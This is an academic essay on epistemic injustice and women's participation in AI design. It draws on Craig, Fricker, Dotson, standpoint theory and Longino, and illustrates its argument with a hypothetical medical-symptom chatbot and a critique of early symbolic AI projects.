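# Women as knowledge contributors in AI development: epistemic injustice and participation in design

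## Two ways of taking part in AI: giving data and giving judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get most of their abilities from data, including text, photographs, medical files, purchase histories, and the labels that paid workers attach to them. Women produce much of this data but hold a minority of the positions in which people decide what an AI system is for, what its categories mean and how to test it. Some philosophers and sociologists call this gap an *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to a person in her capacity as someone who knows things, and argue that it also makes the technology worse. Both claims rest on a distinction between supplying data and supplying judgement. Philosophers had worked out a version of this distinction before anyone applied it to AI.

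### Sources of information and informants

A *source of information* is a person or thing, such as a barometer, from which others draw facts, whether or not it tells them anything. An *informant* tells others something, and they believe or question her as someone who knows. A guest who arrives with a dripping umbrella is a source of information if her host concludes from it that it is raining. If she tells him that it is raining, she is also an informant.

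The philosopher Edward Craig drew this distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), a book about why human beings have a concept of knowledge. His answer, roughly, is that people who live together need true beliefs, cannot discover all of them alone, and so need a way to identify the people worth asking. He ties knowledge to informants rather than to sources. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list what a good informant has in Craig's typical case. She is honest and likely enough to be right for the inquirer's needs. The inquirer can reach her, understand her and come to believe what she tells him. He can also detect that she is a good person to ask. This last condition can fail even when a woman is right, honest and within reach, because her listener may not see in her the signs that he associates with knowing.

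Craig also saw an ethical side to the matter. MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* that an informant, unlike a barometer, understands why the inquirer wants to know. This understanding lets the informant offer useful information that nobody asked for. For example, the guest who reports the rain may notice a basket of wet washing by the door and add that the rain should stop by four.

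Miranda Fricker builds her account of epistemic injustice partly on Craig's distinction. In *Group Testimony?*, she tests the distinction with the example of a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose. His nose is evidence that the afternoon was sunny, and so is a remark she overhears him make to a companion about forgetting the sun cream. He has told the companion something but has told her nothing, so for her his words are evidence in much the same way as his nose.

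Much of the text in AI training data is like that overheard remark. A woman who describes her symptoms on a health forum is an informant to the members who read and reply, but a source to a company that copies the forum to train a language model. Nobody at the company asks her what she meant, and she has no chance to correct a misreading.

Using people as sources of data is often harmless, as when an epidemiologist counts hospital admissions. The objection here is to cases where people have something to say about a question but can contribute only data for others to interpret.

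An informant still answers a question that someone else has framed, so describing participation in AI development requires two more terms. A *knowledge contributor* is a person whose judgement helps decide what a system is for, what its categories mean or whether it works. A *data provider* is a person whose records, behaviour or labels go into the system but who has no say in how others interpret them.

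### The steps of building a system, and who judges what

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, the computer scientists Suresh and Guttag (2019) follow an imaginary loan-approval system from start to finish. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for AI systems in general in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. Together, the two accounts give seven steps.

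1. Purpose. Someone decides that a computer should help to approve loans, and for which lender and which borrowers. Bachmann and colleagues place a prior decision here, namely whether anyone should build the system at all.
2. Categories. The team decides what the system will predict. "Creditworthy" is an idea, and no file contains it, so the team picks something measurable, such as a credit score, to stand in for it.
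3. Data. The team chooses whose records to use: everyone in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. Each choice leaves out different people.
4. Labels. Every record needs an answer attached, for example that this applicant repaid and that one did not. Sometimes the files already hold the answer. Sometimes workers supply it, and when they disagree somebody has to choose a rule for combining their answers.
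5. Training. A program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, by a measure that the developers have picked. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes the point that even a criterion as plain as predictive power is vague, and that data scientists have to specify it before they can apply it.
6. Testing. The developers run the model on records that they held back. Applicants worry about wrongful refusals and lenders about bad debts, so the team decides which errors to count and how heavily.
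7. Release. The model produces a score, and someone decides how high a score means approval. Someone also decides whether the test results are good enough to put the system into use.

Real projects loop back through these steps and skip some of them. Chatbot makers usually start from a general language model that another company has trained, so people outside the project have already made many of the judgements. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few people still make many of the consequential choices centrally. People who contribute data by solving image puzzles on websites or writing reviews often do not recognise this as work, and they have little influence over the design.

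An *embedded norm* is an assumption about users, values or proper behaviour that developers build, intentionally or not, into a system's purpose, categories, data, tests or defaults. Suresh and Guttag open with a simplified scenario that shows how this happens. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses them more often in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the results for women improve. A co-worker trains a model to judge applicants for laboratory jobs, using their résumés and the ratings people gave them. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds data on many more women, but the results don't change.

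The medical model had too few examples, but the hiring model's problem was how its maker measured suitability. The maker used raters' opinions of a candidate as the measure, so the data reflected the raters' assumptions about who makes a good technician. Adding more résumés only added more ratings shaped by the same assumptions.

Data and judgement remedy different faults in AI systems. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), diagnostic tools have misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men because the training data leaned towards male cases. If that explanation is right, a developer could fix the fault by obtaining more women's records, without asking any women for their judgement. A norm built into a category is harder to change, because someone has to notice it and have enough standing in the project to change the category.

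### One patient in five roles

In an invented case, a company is building a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week, or rest at home. For chest pain, its developers work from the textbook pattern of crushing pain that spreads into the left arm. Ruth, who is fifty-four, had nausea and a dull pressure in her chest and between her shoulder blades. Her doctor wrote "anxiety" and sent her home. Three days later, another hospital found that she had had a heart attack.

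Ruth's symptoms are hypothetical, but the setting is real. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) cites healthcare's tendency to discount women's accounts of their symptoms and pain as an example of epistemic injustice, and the Global Health Hub (2026) describes AI in women's health as an area where institutions decide whose knowledge has authority. Suppose that Ruth encounters the chatbot project in five different roles, with the same knowledge each time.

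Ruth is a data provider because the company uses her records. Her file from the first doctor enters the data set, but the second hospital's finding does not. Suresh and Guttag warn that developers often take "diagnosed with" a condition to mean "has" it, although misdiagnosis is more common in some groups, and diagnoses that depend on judging pain differ between men and women. Ruth's file pairs pressure between the shoulder blades with the label "anxiety", and adding the files of a thousand women with the same history would reinforce the mistake. In some countries Ruth may be able to withdraw her record, but she has no way to change how it is interpreted.

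**As a data worker**, someone a company pays to label, rate, write or clean training material, Ruth follows a written guide to sort descriptions of symptoms into the chatbot's three answers. The guide reserves "call an ambulance" for crushing pain, but she chooses it for a description very like her own. Two other workers follow the guide, the company takes the majority answer, and a quality check may count hers as an error. She can choose a label, which the majority can overrule, but she can't change the guide or the three answers. She is still a data provider, though a paid one with relevant knowledge.

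**As a consulted user**, she becomes an informant. She spends an hour trying a prototype while two members of the team take notes. She tells them that the chatbot asked about her chest and her arm but never about her back, and that she would not have called the feeling "pain". The team had not thought to ask about the word. She can change what the developers know, but they decide whether to add a question about the back or file her remark as a minor wording issue.

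Frameworks exist that grade participation from bare consultation up to shared control, and Bachmann and colleagues offer a formal way to see what bare consultation can lack. Let *f* be the AI system, *X* what a patient types, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ the stated preferences of *n* people with an interest in the system. The output is then

*Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ).

If the output is always the same as *f*(*X*) alone, the preferences make no difference. Such a system still satisfies anonymity, a classic fairness condition that requires equal treatment of all participants, because it gives no weight to anyone's preferences. The model doesn't count the developing company among the *n* people, because the company decides what *f* is. Ruth, the consulted user, provides one of the *P*s.

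**As a designer**, she helps to decide what *f* is. She can propose that the team label cases by what doctors found over the following month instead of at the first visit. She can also suggest adding questions about the back and jaw, and ask the testers to count missed heart attacks separately for women and men. Each proposal would change a category, a label or a test, and each makes her a knowledge contributor if the team gives it a proper hearing.

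Whether it does depends on her colleagues. An *epistemic peer* here means someone whose reasons and objections carry the same weight in a project as those of the other people deciding. (Philosophers who write about disagreement usually use the phrase for a person with equally good evidence and ability.) A peer can still lose an argument. A colleague may fairly object that Ruth's heart attack is a single case and doesn't show how common such symptoms are, and she should answer with figures. But she is not a peer if the lead engineer can trust the textbook pattern without evidence while she needs a study to question it.

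As the person who can stop a release, Ruth reads the chatbot's test report. The company's target is to miss no more than 10 in every 100 heart attacks. The test set contains 300 heart attacks, 200 in men and 100 in women. The chatbot missed 12 of the men's and 15 of the women's, 27 in all, or 9 in 100, so it meets the target. But among women alone it missed 15 in 100, and Ruth can refuse to release it until that figure comes down.

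Even this role has limits. She can base a refusal only on numbers she has seen, and if no designer had asked for separate counts, she would have seen only the single figure of 9. Refusing also does not improve the chatbot's questions. Bachmann and colleagues want people to agree on measures and thresholds at the start of development, and they add that people may still need to decide together at the end whether the system has met them. Someone who joins only for that last decision has to use measures and thresholds that others chose.

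### Three questions that need separate answers

Ruth's case helps separate three questions that writers on this subject often treat as one. Do women have less access than men to the roles where people design AI systems and stop their release? If so, does that wrong them as knowers? And does bringing women into those roles change what companies build?

Suppose the chatbot company has no women among its designers. Its managers may think that women reason badly about engineering, few women may have applied, or the company may be three brothers who have never considered anyone's application. Only in the first case has anyone judged women to be less capable as knowers. The other cases may still reflect some injustice in schooling, pay or the division of work at home, but it would take further argument to show that this wrongs women *as knowers*. A woman can also be present and still be wronged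 as a knower. Ruth may have a desk, a title and a vote, and a headcount would include her, but her colleagues may dismiss her objections because of her sex.

Whether a team wrongs someone is also a separate question from how its product turns out. Suppose the team ignores Ruth out of prejudice, and a male cardiologist happens to suggest the same changes a week later. The chatbot turns out well, but her colleagues have still wronged her. Or suppose the company wants more women as customers, so it carefully interviews hundreds of them and uses what they report to improve the chatbot a great deal, but gives none of them a part in its decisions. Women's knowledge has changed the product, but it remains open whether the company has treated those women as knowers or only as useful instruments.

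Including women as designers may also change little. The client may have already fixed the system's purpose, and the new designers may have had the same training and textbook as the men. If Ruth's own heart attack had followed the textbook pattern, she might never have questioned it.

Each question therefore needs a different kind of support. Counts of who holds which job are evidence about access. Deciding whether unequal access wrongs women as knowers takes moral argument, including an account of what that kind of wrong is. To learn whether including women changes the technology, researchers have to compare projects that differ in who makes the decisions and in as little else as possible.

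## The argument from epistemic injustice

Writers who call women's position in AI an epistemic injustice usually start from Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which describes two kinds. One happens between a speaker and a hearer, and the other can happen before anyone speaks.

### Disbelief and missing concepts

A speaker suffers *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker (2007, ch. 1) takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley murdered her missing fiancé. She has found in Ripley's possession the rings that her fiancé had said he would never take off. Her fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, dismisses this as "female intuition". He may mean it kindly, but he discounts her word because she is a woman, when he ought to match his trust to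 the evidence that she is telling the truth.

The injustice requires prejudice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his views on a dispute in ethics. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker calls the philosopher's misjudgment an unlucky mistake rather than an injustice, and says it would still not be an injustice if the search had been very careless.

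Fricker also distinguishes prejudices that affect a person in one area of life from those that affect them in many. Journal referees who distrust a certain research method may ruin an author's career, but that prejudice won't affect her in court or at the bank. Prejudice against women affects them in all these places, and Fricker treats the injustices it causes as the central ones. An engineer who ignores whatever colleagues learn from interviews wrongs men and women alike, but only in that one area. If he ignores interview findings only when a woman reports them, he commits the kind of injustice Fricker treats as central.

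*Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people cannot understand or convey their own experience because their group had little part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, women were distressed by various kinds of behaviour at work but had no concept that connected the incidents, so they could neither fully understand their discomfort nor explain it to others. Consciousness-raising groups, in which women compared their experiences, helped to supply the concept. The men who harassed them had also lacked it, but this did not disadvantage the men.

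No particular person commits this second kind of injustice. Fricker traces it to *hermeneutical marginalisation*, which *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) defines as a group's structural exclusion from the practices that shape shared ways of interpreting experience.

A speaker who is disbelieved can lose her job or, in a courtroom, her liberty, but Fricker holds that disbelief wrongs her even when nothing further comes of it. Perrine's *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice* sets out Fricker's reasoning, which starts from Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information. A prejudiced hearer refuses to treat the speaker as an informant and treats her only as a source, which Fricker compares to a felled tree whose rings reveal its age. This wrongs her much as Kant thought it wrong to treat a person merely as a means.

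### The argument about AI design

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Choosing an AI system's purpose, categories and tests is work that people do as knowers, and it helps to fix the concepts that others will have to live with.
2. Women supply much of the data for AI systems but hold a minority of the positions in which people do this work.
3. Unjust causes account for much of that shortfall.
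4. To shut people out of such work through unjust causes, while using their data, is to wrong them as knowers.
5. So AI development, as companies now organise it, wrongs women as knowers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 has to be checked by counting, but it also needs careful reading. A man whose hospital file trains a model usually has no say in that model either, so the complaint on behalf of women has to be that they are less likely than men to get a say.

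### Are a system's categories like shared concepts?

Under Premise 1, design is a kind of concept-making. Suppose that, before anyone spoke of sexual harassment, a large employer had installed software that sorted staff complaints into pay, safety and personal disputes. A secretary reports that her manager keeps touching her. The software files this as a personal dispute and books them a session with a mediator. More data would not help, just as more résumés would not help the hiring model. Somebody would have to see what complaints like hers had in common and then add a category for them.

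Adding the category would be much like what the consciousness-raising groups did. It determines which experiences are grouped together, and therefore what a person can communicate to an institution that hears from people only through the software.

The comparison is imperfect because a concept such as sexual harassment belongs to a whole language, whereas the software belongs to one employer, and the secretary can still tell a friend what happened in her own words. That difference shrinks as more organisations use the same model. In another respect, the complaint against AI developers is easier to make than Fricker's, because a product team chose those three categories and someone can ask them why, whereas nobody in particular left "sexual harassment" out of English.

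Women's absence from the team is marginalisation, which is only the background to hermeneutical injustice. The injustice occurs when the categories fail someone, as they fail the secretary. If an all-male team happened to choose categories that served women well, women would have been marginalised but would not have suffered this particular wrong.

The other qualification is that women may already have the concept. Fricker wrote as though a gap in the shared concepts left everyone unable to understand the experience. Several later philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson and Trystan Goetze, objected that a marginalised group can understand its own experience well and still fail to communicate it to others. Kristie Dotson (2012) describes a related wrong, *contributory injustice*, in which a hearer wilfully disregards a speaker's concepts and so interprets what she says through his own.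 *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* similarly criticises researchers who study a community and neglect the concepts its members already have.

Dotson's idea fits AI projects better than the story of the missing name does. The patient in the symptom-chatbot example understood her experience when she told the developers that she would not have called the feeling in her chest "pain", and they could have used what she told them. If they dismissed it as a point of wording because their own term suited them, they did her a contributory injustice. If they never thought of changing the question, the case for calling it a contributory injustice is weaker, since Dotson's definition requires wilfulness.

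Much of the literature that applies Fricker to AI is about something else, namely what systems put out. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe four wrongs:

- a model repeats socially biased views from its training data
- people use a model to fabricate discrediting material on purpose
- a model lacks the concepts to interpret some people's experience
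- some groups get worse access to information than others because of it

All four could happen with a product that men and women had designed in equal numbers. The taxonomy in Mollema (2025) also deals largely with opaque models and their outputs, though it includes the exclusion of the global South from AI governance, which concerns who makes decisions.

*Automating Sexual Injustice* (2026) examines the design of female-styled sex robots. It argues that their interfaces discredit what women know about their own sexuality and narrow the ideas through which people understand consent. It proposes, among other things, grounding the designs in evidence and modelling active consent. Even so, its criticism is mainly of assumptions built into the product, and a male designer who read the right research could remove some of them. *Equity Bias* comes closer to the argument above because it asks whose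 knowledge a system encodes and who has the power to contest it. It proposes a framework but gives no evidence that projects run this way turn out better.

### When nobody is prejudiced

The hardest case for the argument is a woman who is good at mathematics, trains as a pharmacist and never applies for a job in AI. No engineer has ever doubted her word. Her absence from AI may not be unfair. If it is, it may be unfair in the way that a bad school or a low wage is, without wronging her as a knower.

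Fricker's book gives this objection considerable support. She set aside unequal shares of goods such as education and information because there was "nothing very distinctively epistemic" about them. She also argued that credibility doesn't need to be rationed, because it isn't scarce and a hearer can believe everyone who deserves it. Places on a design team are scarce, however, so a team with five places must turn away a sixth good candidate, and doing so is no insult to her.

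McGlynn's survey *Epistemic Injustice* reports that critics such as David Coady pressed Fricker on this point and that she conceded it. She now recognizes *distributive* epistemic injustice, an unfair share of epistemic goods and opportunities, alongside the *discriminatory* kind, which includes her original two types. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists a more specific term from Nikolaidis (2021), *formative* epistemic injustice, for social arrangements that limit a person's development as a knower. Distributive and formative injustice would both apply to the pharmacist if her school steered girls away from computing.

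It is less obvious that they cover a job, because a job provides several goods. Suppose an AI company unfairly turns a woman down and a court later makes it pay her everything she would have earned. Her income is now fair, but she still had no part in deciding what the system's categories mean. If that loss matters, the original wrong was more than an unfair share of income.

In his 2010 reply to Fricker, Christopher Hookway points out that people act as knowers in many ways besides telling others things. They raise questions, judge which ones are worth pursuing and test each other's answers. In his example, a pupil asks something in class as a contribution to the discussion, but the teacher takes it as a request for information. The teacher may believe everything the pupil says and still leave the pupil out of the inquiry. The same can happen in user testing when developers trust a woman's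 report that a question confused her but never consider that she might be disputing whether it was the right question.

In Hookway's example a teacher misjudges a pupil, but other accounts of epistemic injustice don't depend on an individual misjudging someone. Anderson (2012), as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the ordinary habits of favouring one's own group and coming to share a picture of the world with people one sees often. Both habits are innocent, and they even help a group working on a common problem. They do harm when unequal groups live and work apart, because the advantaged group then discounts what the others say or can't follow it. Anderson's remedy is to integrate the groups, which supports hiring women into AI teams even where nobody on those teams thinks badly of women.

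Perrine drops prejudice from the definition of testimonial injustice. On his view, a person suffers it when something interferes in an important way with her capacity to give knowledge. The interference may be external, as when a doctor never asks her or a state bars her from education, but it may also be internal. Fricker describes a woman who stopped making proposals in meetings and passed them to a male colleague to put forward, because people rarely took them seriously when they came from her.

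The main weakness here is the word "important", for which Perrine admits he has no criterion. He also defends his view by pointing out that a doctor can harm a patient without ill will by giving her medicine she is allergic to. That is true, but few people would call it an injustice if nobody could have foreseen the allergy. The argument about AI depends on harm that is also unfair, so examples of harm without ill will are not enough to support it.

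An overlooked idea in Fricker's chapter applies to the same problem. She writes that social power can operate without anyone in particular exercising it. Her example is a group whose members do not vote, though no one stops them, because they share the belief that people like them aren't political. A girl who grows up thinking that people like her don't write software is in a similar position, and if she later chooses pharmacy, that belief is part of the reason.

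So the answer depends on why a given woman is absent:

| Why she is not on the design team | What kind of wrong this is, if any |
|---|---|
| Managers think women reason badly about engineering | Testimonial injustice, in Fricker's original sense |
| Her school kept girls out of computing | Distributive and formative epistemic injustice |
| She thinks that people like her don't build software | Structural power, with nobody in particular to blame |
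| Teams recruit their friends, and their friends are men | Segregation, which is unjust where the groups are already unequal |
| She wants to do research but cannot get childcare | Interference with her capacity to know |
| She likes pharmacy better and would in a fair society too | None |

In practice, it is hard to tell a woman who never felt that software was for her from one who simply prefers pharmacy, and both may be true of the same woman. Premise 3 requires only that a large part of the shortfall has unjust causes, not that anyone sort every case. Someone who thinks free preference explains nearly all of the shortfall should reject the argument here.

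### Gaps in data about women

Newey and Rennick (2025), in *Epistemic Deprivation*, argue that epistemic deprivation is a different kind of epistemic wrong. They define it as lacking valuable knowledge, or being impeded in getting it, for no good reason. Their cases are gender data gaps, which arise when researchers collect data mostly on men or fail to report results separately for women and men.

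One case concerns generic drugs, which contain the same active ingredient as the original brand but often different fillers. Regulators let manufacturers show that a generic behaves like the original in the body, usually in short studies of young, healthy men. In such studies of ranitidine, a filler called polyethylene glycol raised the amount of drug that reached the bloodstream by 63 percent, so researchers concluded that a smaller dose would be enough. Later work found that the same filler lowered the amount by 24 percent in women. At an equal dose, the generic was therefore about half as effective for women as for men (76 versus 163 percent of the amount absorbed without the filler).

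Newey and Rennick argue that a woman who takes this drug is worse off as a knower as well as a patient. She falsely believes that it suits her, and reading the leaflet won't correct this. If she searches the trial reports and learns that nobody tested the drug on women, she may drop the false belief. But she gains no true belief to replace it, while a man gets a better answer with less effort.

They distinguish this from Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice, testimonial and hermeneutical. A woman who reads car-safety ratings has no hearer who might disbelieve her, and she understands what "safe" means, but she lacks a fact about her own body in a crash. They class the history of women's heart attacks as partly hermeneutical, because patients and doctors lacked the idea that the women's symptoms were those of a heart attack.

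The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the company behind the symptom chatbot published the chatbot's overall rate of missed heart attacks but withheld the higher rate for women. A woman deciding whether to rely on it would lack a fact that matters to her safety, for no good reason.

This is evidence that women who use AI systems are wronged, whereas premise 4 is about women shut out of building them. An all-male team could end the deprivation by collecting the right data and publishing the separate figures. Newey and Rennick trace many gaps to the assumption that men can stand in for everyone, and it may take someone with a different outlook to notice an assumption like that. But the claim that women would notice it needs separate support.

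### Is "mere source of information" the right description?

Premise 4 relies partly on the picture of women as raw material for other people's knowledge. Philosophers have disputed that picture even in Fricker's own cases.

Perrine objects that prejudiced hearers don't usually treat speakers as sources at all. Someone who counts tree rings learns the tree's age, but Greenleaf learns nothing from Sherwood because he doesn't believe her. A hearer whose prejudice only lowers his trust may still take the speaker's word, and so treat her as an informant. Prejudice on one topic also doesn't amount to denying that a person is a knower. Perrine imagines a customer who discounts his mechanic's views on the stock market because the mechanic never went to college, but relies on him completely about cars.

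This objection is a bigger problem for Fricker than for the argument about AI. A company that copies a health forum uses the forum's members as sources, but nobody at the company has disbelieved them, so this is a poor example of testimonial injustice.

McGlynn tries to defend the idea of objectification by widening it to include treating speakers as tools for one's own inquiry, or as interchangeable with others of their group. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, replies with everyday cases in which such treatment wrongs no one. A traveller listens in on a fellow passenger's talk about the weather at their destination, purely to decide whether to take a cab. Someone considering a class-action lawsuit collects statements from people affected, and for that purpose one statement is as good as another. Much of the data collection behind AI is similar. Premise 4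 therefore has to rest on the unjust exclusion that accompanies the use of women's data, not on that use alone.

Gaile Pohlhaus offers a rival description, *derivatization*, a term she takes from the philosopher Ann Cahill. To derivatize a woman is to treat her as a reflection of one's own outlook. The hearer accepts that she knows things only as long as what she knows fits the world as he already sees it. This describes rather well the kind of design meeting in which colleagues find a woman's remarks convincing only when they confirm the plan.

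Cusick (2019), in *Testifying Bodies*, also prefers derivatization. She argues that where identity prejudice is widespread, people can be mistreated even as sources, because others do not read the facts about them neutrally. This matters for data because medical records can contain these misreadings, such as a woman's heart attack recorded as "anxiety."

Crawford finds derivatization no better as an account of the basic wrong. Greenleaf does not see Sherwood as a copy of himself, since he thinks she is ruled by emotion and he is not. Emmalon Davis's cases support the same objection. Classmates who assume that an Asian-American student must be right about a maths problem give him too much credit, and they value him because they think he is different. A woman whose colleagues ask her only what women want is in a similar position.

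Crawford's own proposal draws on the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if the people affected could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. A speaker could reasonably reject a principle that let hearers believe her less out of prejudice. A hearer who does this denies her standing to help set the terms on which they deal with each other.

Crawford writes about conversations, so applying her test to companies takes an extra step. Women could reasonably reject an arrangement that used everyone's records but gave men's objections more weight in deciding what the records mean. They would find it harder to reject one that used everyone's records and gave a say to a small, fairly chosen group, since no project can have a million designers. On this version of the argument, women are wronged by unfair terms for becoming more than data providers, not by being data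 providers, so the argument doesn't need the comparison with a felled tree.

### Has the concept stretched too far?

Fricker began with two kinds of epistemic injustice, but this section alone has also used contributory, distributive and formative kinds, plus epistemic deprivation. If every unfairness that involves knowledge counts as an epistemic injustice, then calling the shortage of women in AI an epistemic injustice may add nothing to calling it unfair.

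Dotson's work shows how far the concept of epistemic injustice can be stretched. She argues that harmful ignorance in a hearer can silence a speaker, whether or not the hearer is prejudiced. McGlynn discusses her example of a three-year-old who doesn't understand a warning about fire and burns someone's property. On Dotson's definitions, the child has committed "epistemic violence" against the person who gave the warning. Many readers will take that as a reason to return to a definition that requires prejudice.

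An account of epistemic injustice that requires prejudice also faces a problem. McGlynn reports a case from Ishani Maitra in which a police officer dismisses a woman's report of rape only because her manner seems shifty. Even if shiftiness is generally a reliable sign of lying, so that the officer is not prejudiced, he seems to have wronged her. One can answer that he failed to do his job, which is a professional fault and not an epistemic one. McGlynn suspects that she would still be wronged if the listener were a private person with no such duty, and that seems right.

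Newey and Rennick answer the charge of inflation with a practical test, adapted from Dotson, that two wrongs are worth distinguishing if they require different remedies. They accept that later theory might treat epistemic deprivation as a form of hermeneutical injustice, but hold that the distinction would still be useful. For example, a carmaker could run focus groups with women and revise its whole idea of safety in response, but still have no data on how women fare in a crash.

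The test also applies to AI teams. Publishing separate error rates for women would not help an engineer whose colleagues ignore her, and teaching those colleagues to listen would not bring in a pharmacist who never applied to join the team.

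## The argument from standpoint and diversity of experience

Leaving women off its design teams may deprive a company of knowledge, which gives it a reason to include them even if it does not care whether it wrongs anyone. Philosophers and social scientists have developed this idea in two ways. Standpoint theorists argue that people in a subordinate position can come to see things that people above them miss. Others argue that a varied group solves problems better than a uniform one, whoever its members are. Writers on AI often treat the two arguments as one, although they need different evidence.

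### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory grew out of Marxism. Marx's followers held that workers could understand capitalism better than owners could, because workers suffered its harms and owners had an interest in overlooking them. In "The Feminist Standpoint" (1983), the political theorist Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women. Women did most of the work of feeding, cleaning and raising people, and men received these services without having to think about them. An account of society that started from women's work would therefore include things that men's accounts left out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, scholars in several disciplines have also begun their inquiries from women's experience, particularly of caring work.

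Software can have the same kind of gap. Suppose a team designs a calendar assistant that counts every hour outside work as free. Someone who spends her evenings looking after a parent would probably see the mistake at once, but a colleague with free evenings might never notice it.

In "Learning from the Outsider Within" (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white households. They saw these families up close without belonging to them, and they could tell that superior talent did not explain white people's power. Collins thought that Black women who became sociologists were in a similar position. They knew the discipline's methods and noticed where its picture of Black families did not match the families they knew.

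In "Situated Knowledges" (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway attacked the ideal of seeing everything from nowhere, which she called a "god trick". She also warned against romanticising the views of people low in a hierarchy, who can be wrong too and whose claims need the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

Sandra Harding drew a rule for research from these ideas. Scientists usually try to keep their values out of the testing of theories, but careful testing won't expose an assumption they all share. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) calls this approach "weak objectivity". "Strong objectivity" requires researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people and to examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding adds that a standpoint outside a discipline gives a critic the distance to assess its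 standards.

The hiring model that Suresh and Guttag imagined could pass every test on held-back résumés, because the raters whose opinions it was trained on also supplied the answers used to test it. A developer who followed Harding would start with the women the raters marked down and ask what the ratings measured.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, state standpoint theory as three claims. Knowledge is *situated*, meaning that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. A standpoint is an *achievement* that a group reaches by reflecting together on the oppression it faces and resisting it. A standpoint can give its holders an *advantage* on some subjects, because they have concepts and habits of attention that others lack.

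Few people would deny that knowledge is situated, since everyone learns from their own experience. The claim that a standpoint must be achieved is more demanding. Ruth, the patient in the symptom-chatbot example, knows that a doctor mistook her heart attack for anxiety. If she joins a patients' group, finds that a dozen other women got the same diagnosis, and works out with them why doctors make it, she has a standpoint on how medicine treats women's pain. That standpoint does not help her choose a learning algorithm or estimate how common her symptoms are.

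Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the theory to data labelling, among other things. The usual majority vote among labellers treats disagreement as noise. If only a few labellers have a standpoint on a subject such as abuse aimed at women, the vote can discard the best-informed answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher extend the point to tasks that have a right answer, such as labelling clinical records, where specialists' disagreements can also be informative. Some dissenting labels are wrong, however, so developers who keep them still have to find out which ones come from people who know more.

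### Criticism among equals

The philosopher Helen Longino also wants more kinds of people in science, but doesn't think any group has a special advantage. She starts from the gap between evidence and theory. Archaeologists have found chipped stones near early human remains. Researchers who thought men's hunting drove human evolution interpreted the stones as hunting tools, while those who thought women's gathering was the main driver interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fit both accounts, so the researchers' interpretations depended on their background assumptions.

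Longino locates objectivity in the community because individuals seldom notice their own assumptions. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she lists four conditions for it: recognised places for criticism, shared standards that critics can appeal to, a willingness in the community to change its views in response, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members. On this view, adding a woman to a team makes it more objective only if her colleagues treat her as an epistemic peer. She can contribute without a standpoint if her assumptions differ from theirs and she has the means to argue for her own.

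Longino's view also raises a difficulty for standpoint theory. If two standpoints conflict, someone has to decide which one gives the better view, and that person also occupies a social position. Her view avoids this difficulty because it relies on open criticism instead of ranking the critics.

Kristen Intemann (2010) tried to combine feminist empiricism and standpoint theory. As Stinson and Vlaad (2024) explain in *A feeling for the algorithm*, feminist empiricists such as Longino want scientists with diverse values, while standpoint theorists want scientists from diverse social positions. Intemann sides with the standpoint theorists on this, because people in different positions have different experiences and so supply a wider range of evidence, even if they share all their values. For example, two engineers may both believe in equal treatment, but perhaps only the one who has been pregnant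 at work notices the problem with a system that times toilet breaks. Intemann keeps the empiricist requirement that claims be supported by evidence.

Her argument is strongest where women's and men's experiences differ in ways that matter for the product. It gives much less reason to include women on a team that predicts faults in wind turbines, although fairness would be as good a reason there as anywhere.

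### Whose knowledge early AI systems held

Alison Adam applied feminist theories of knowledge to AI in *Artificial Knowing* (1998), before machine learning dominated the field. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) revisits her study of two large symbolic AI projects, in which programmers wrote facts and rules for a computer to reason with.

Douglas Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that narrow expert systems lacked. Its engineers typed in facts one at a time and tagged some as knowledge and others as belief. One claim they tagged as knowledge was that American drivers who exceed the speed limit by less than five miles an hour are unlikely to get a ticket. Alison Adam objected that the chance also depends on the driver's age, sex, race and car. The builders called the outlook that Cyc represented "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe", and Adam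 identified it as that of middle-class professional men.

Soar, which Allen Newell founded, took its strategies from studies of how people solve problems. The subjects were all young male students at one American technical institute, but the developers treated the results as a theory of human thinking in general.

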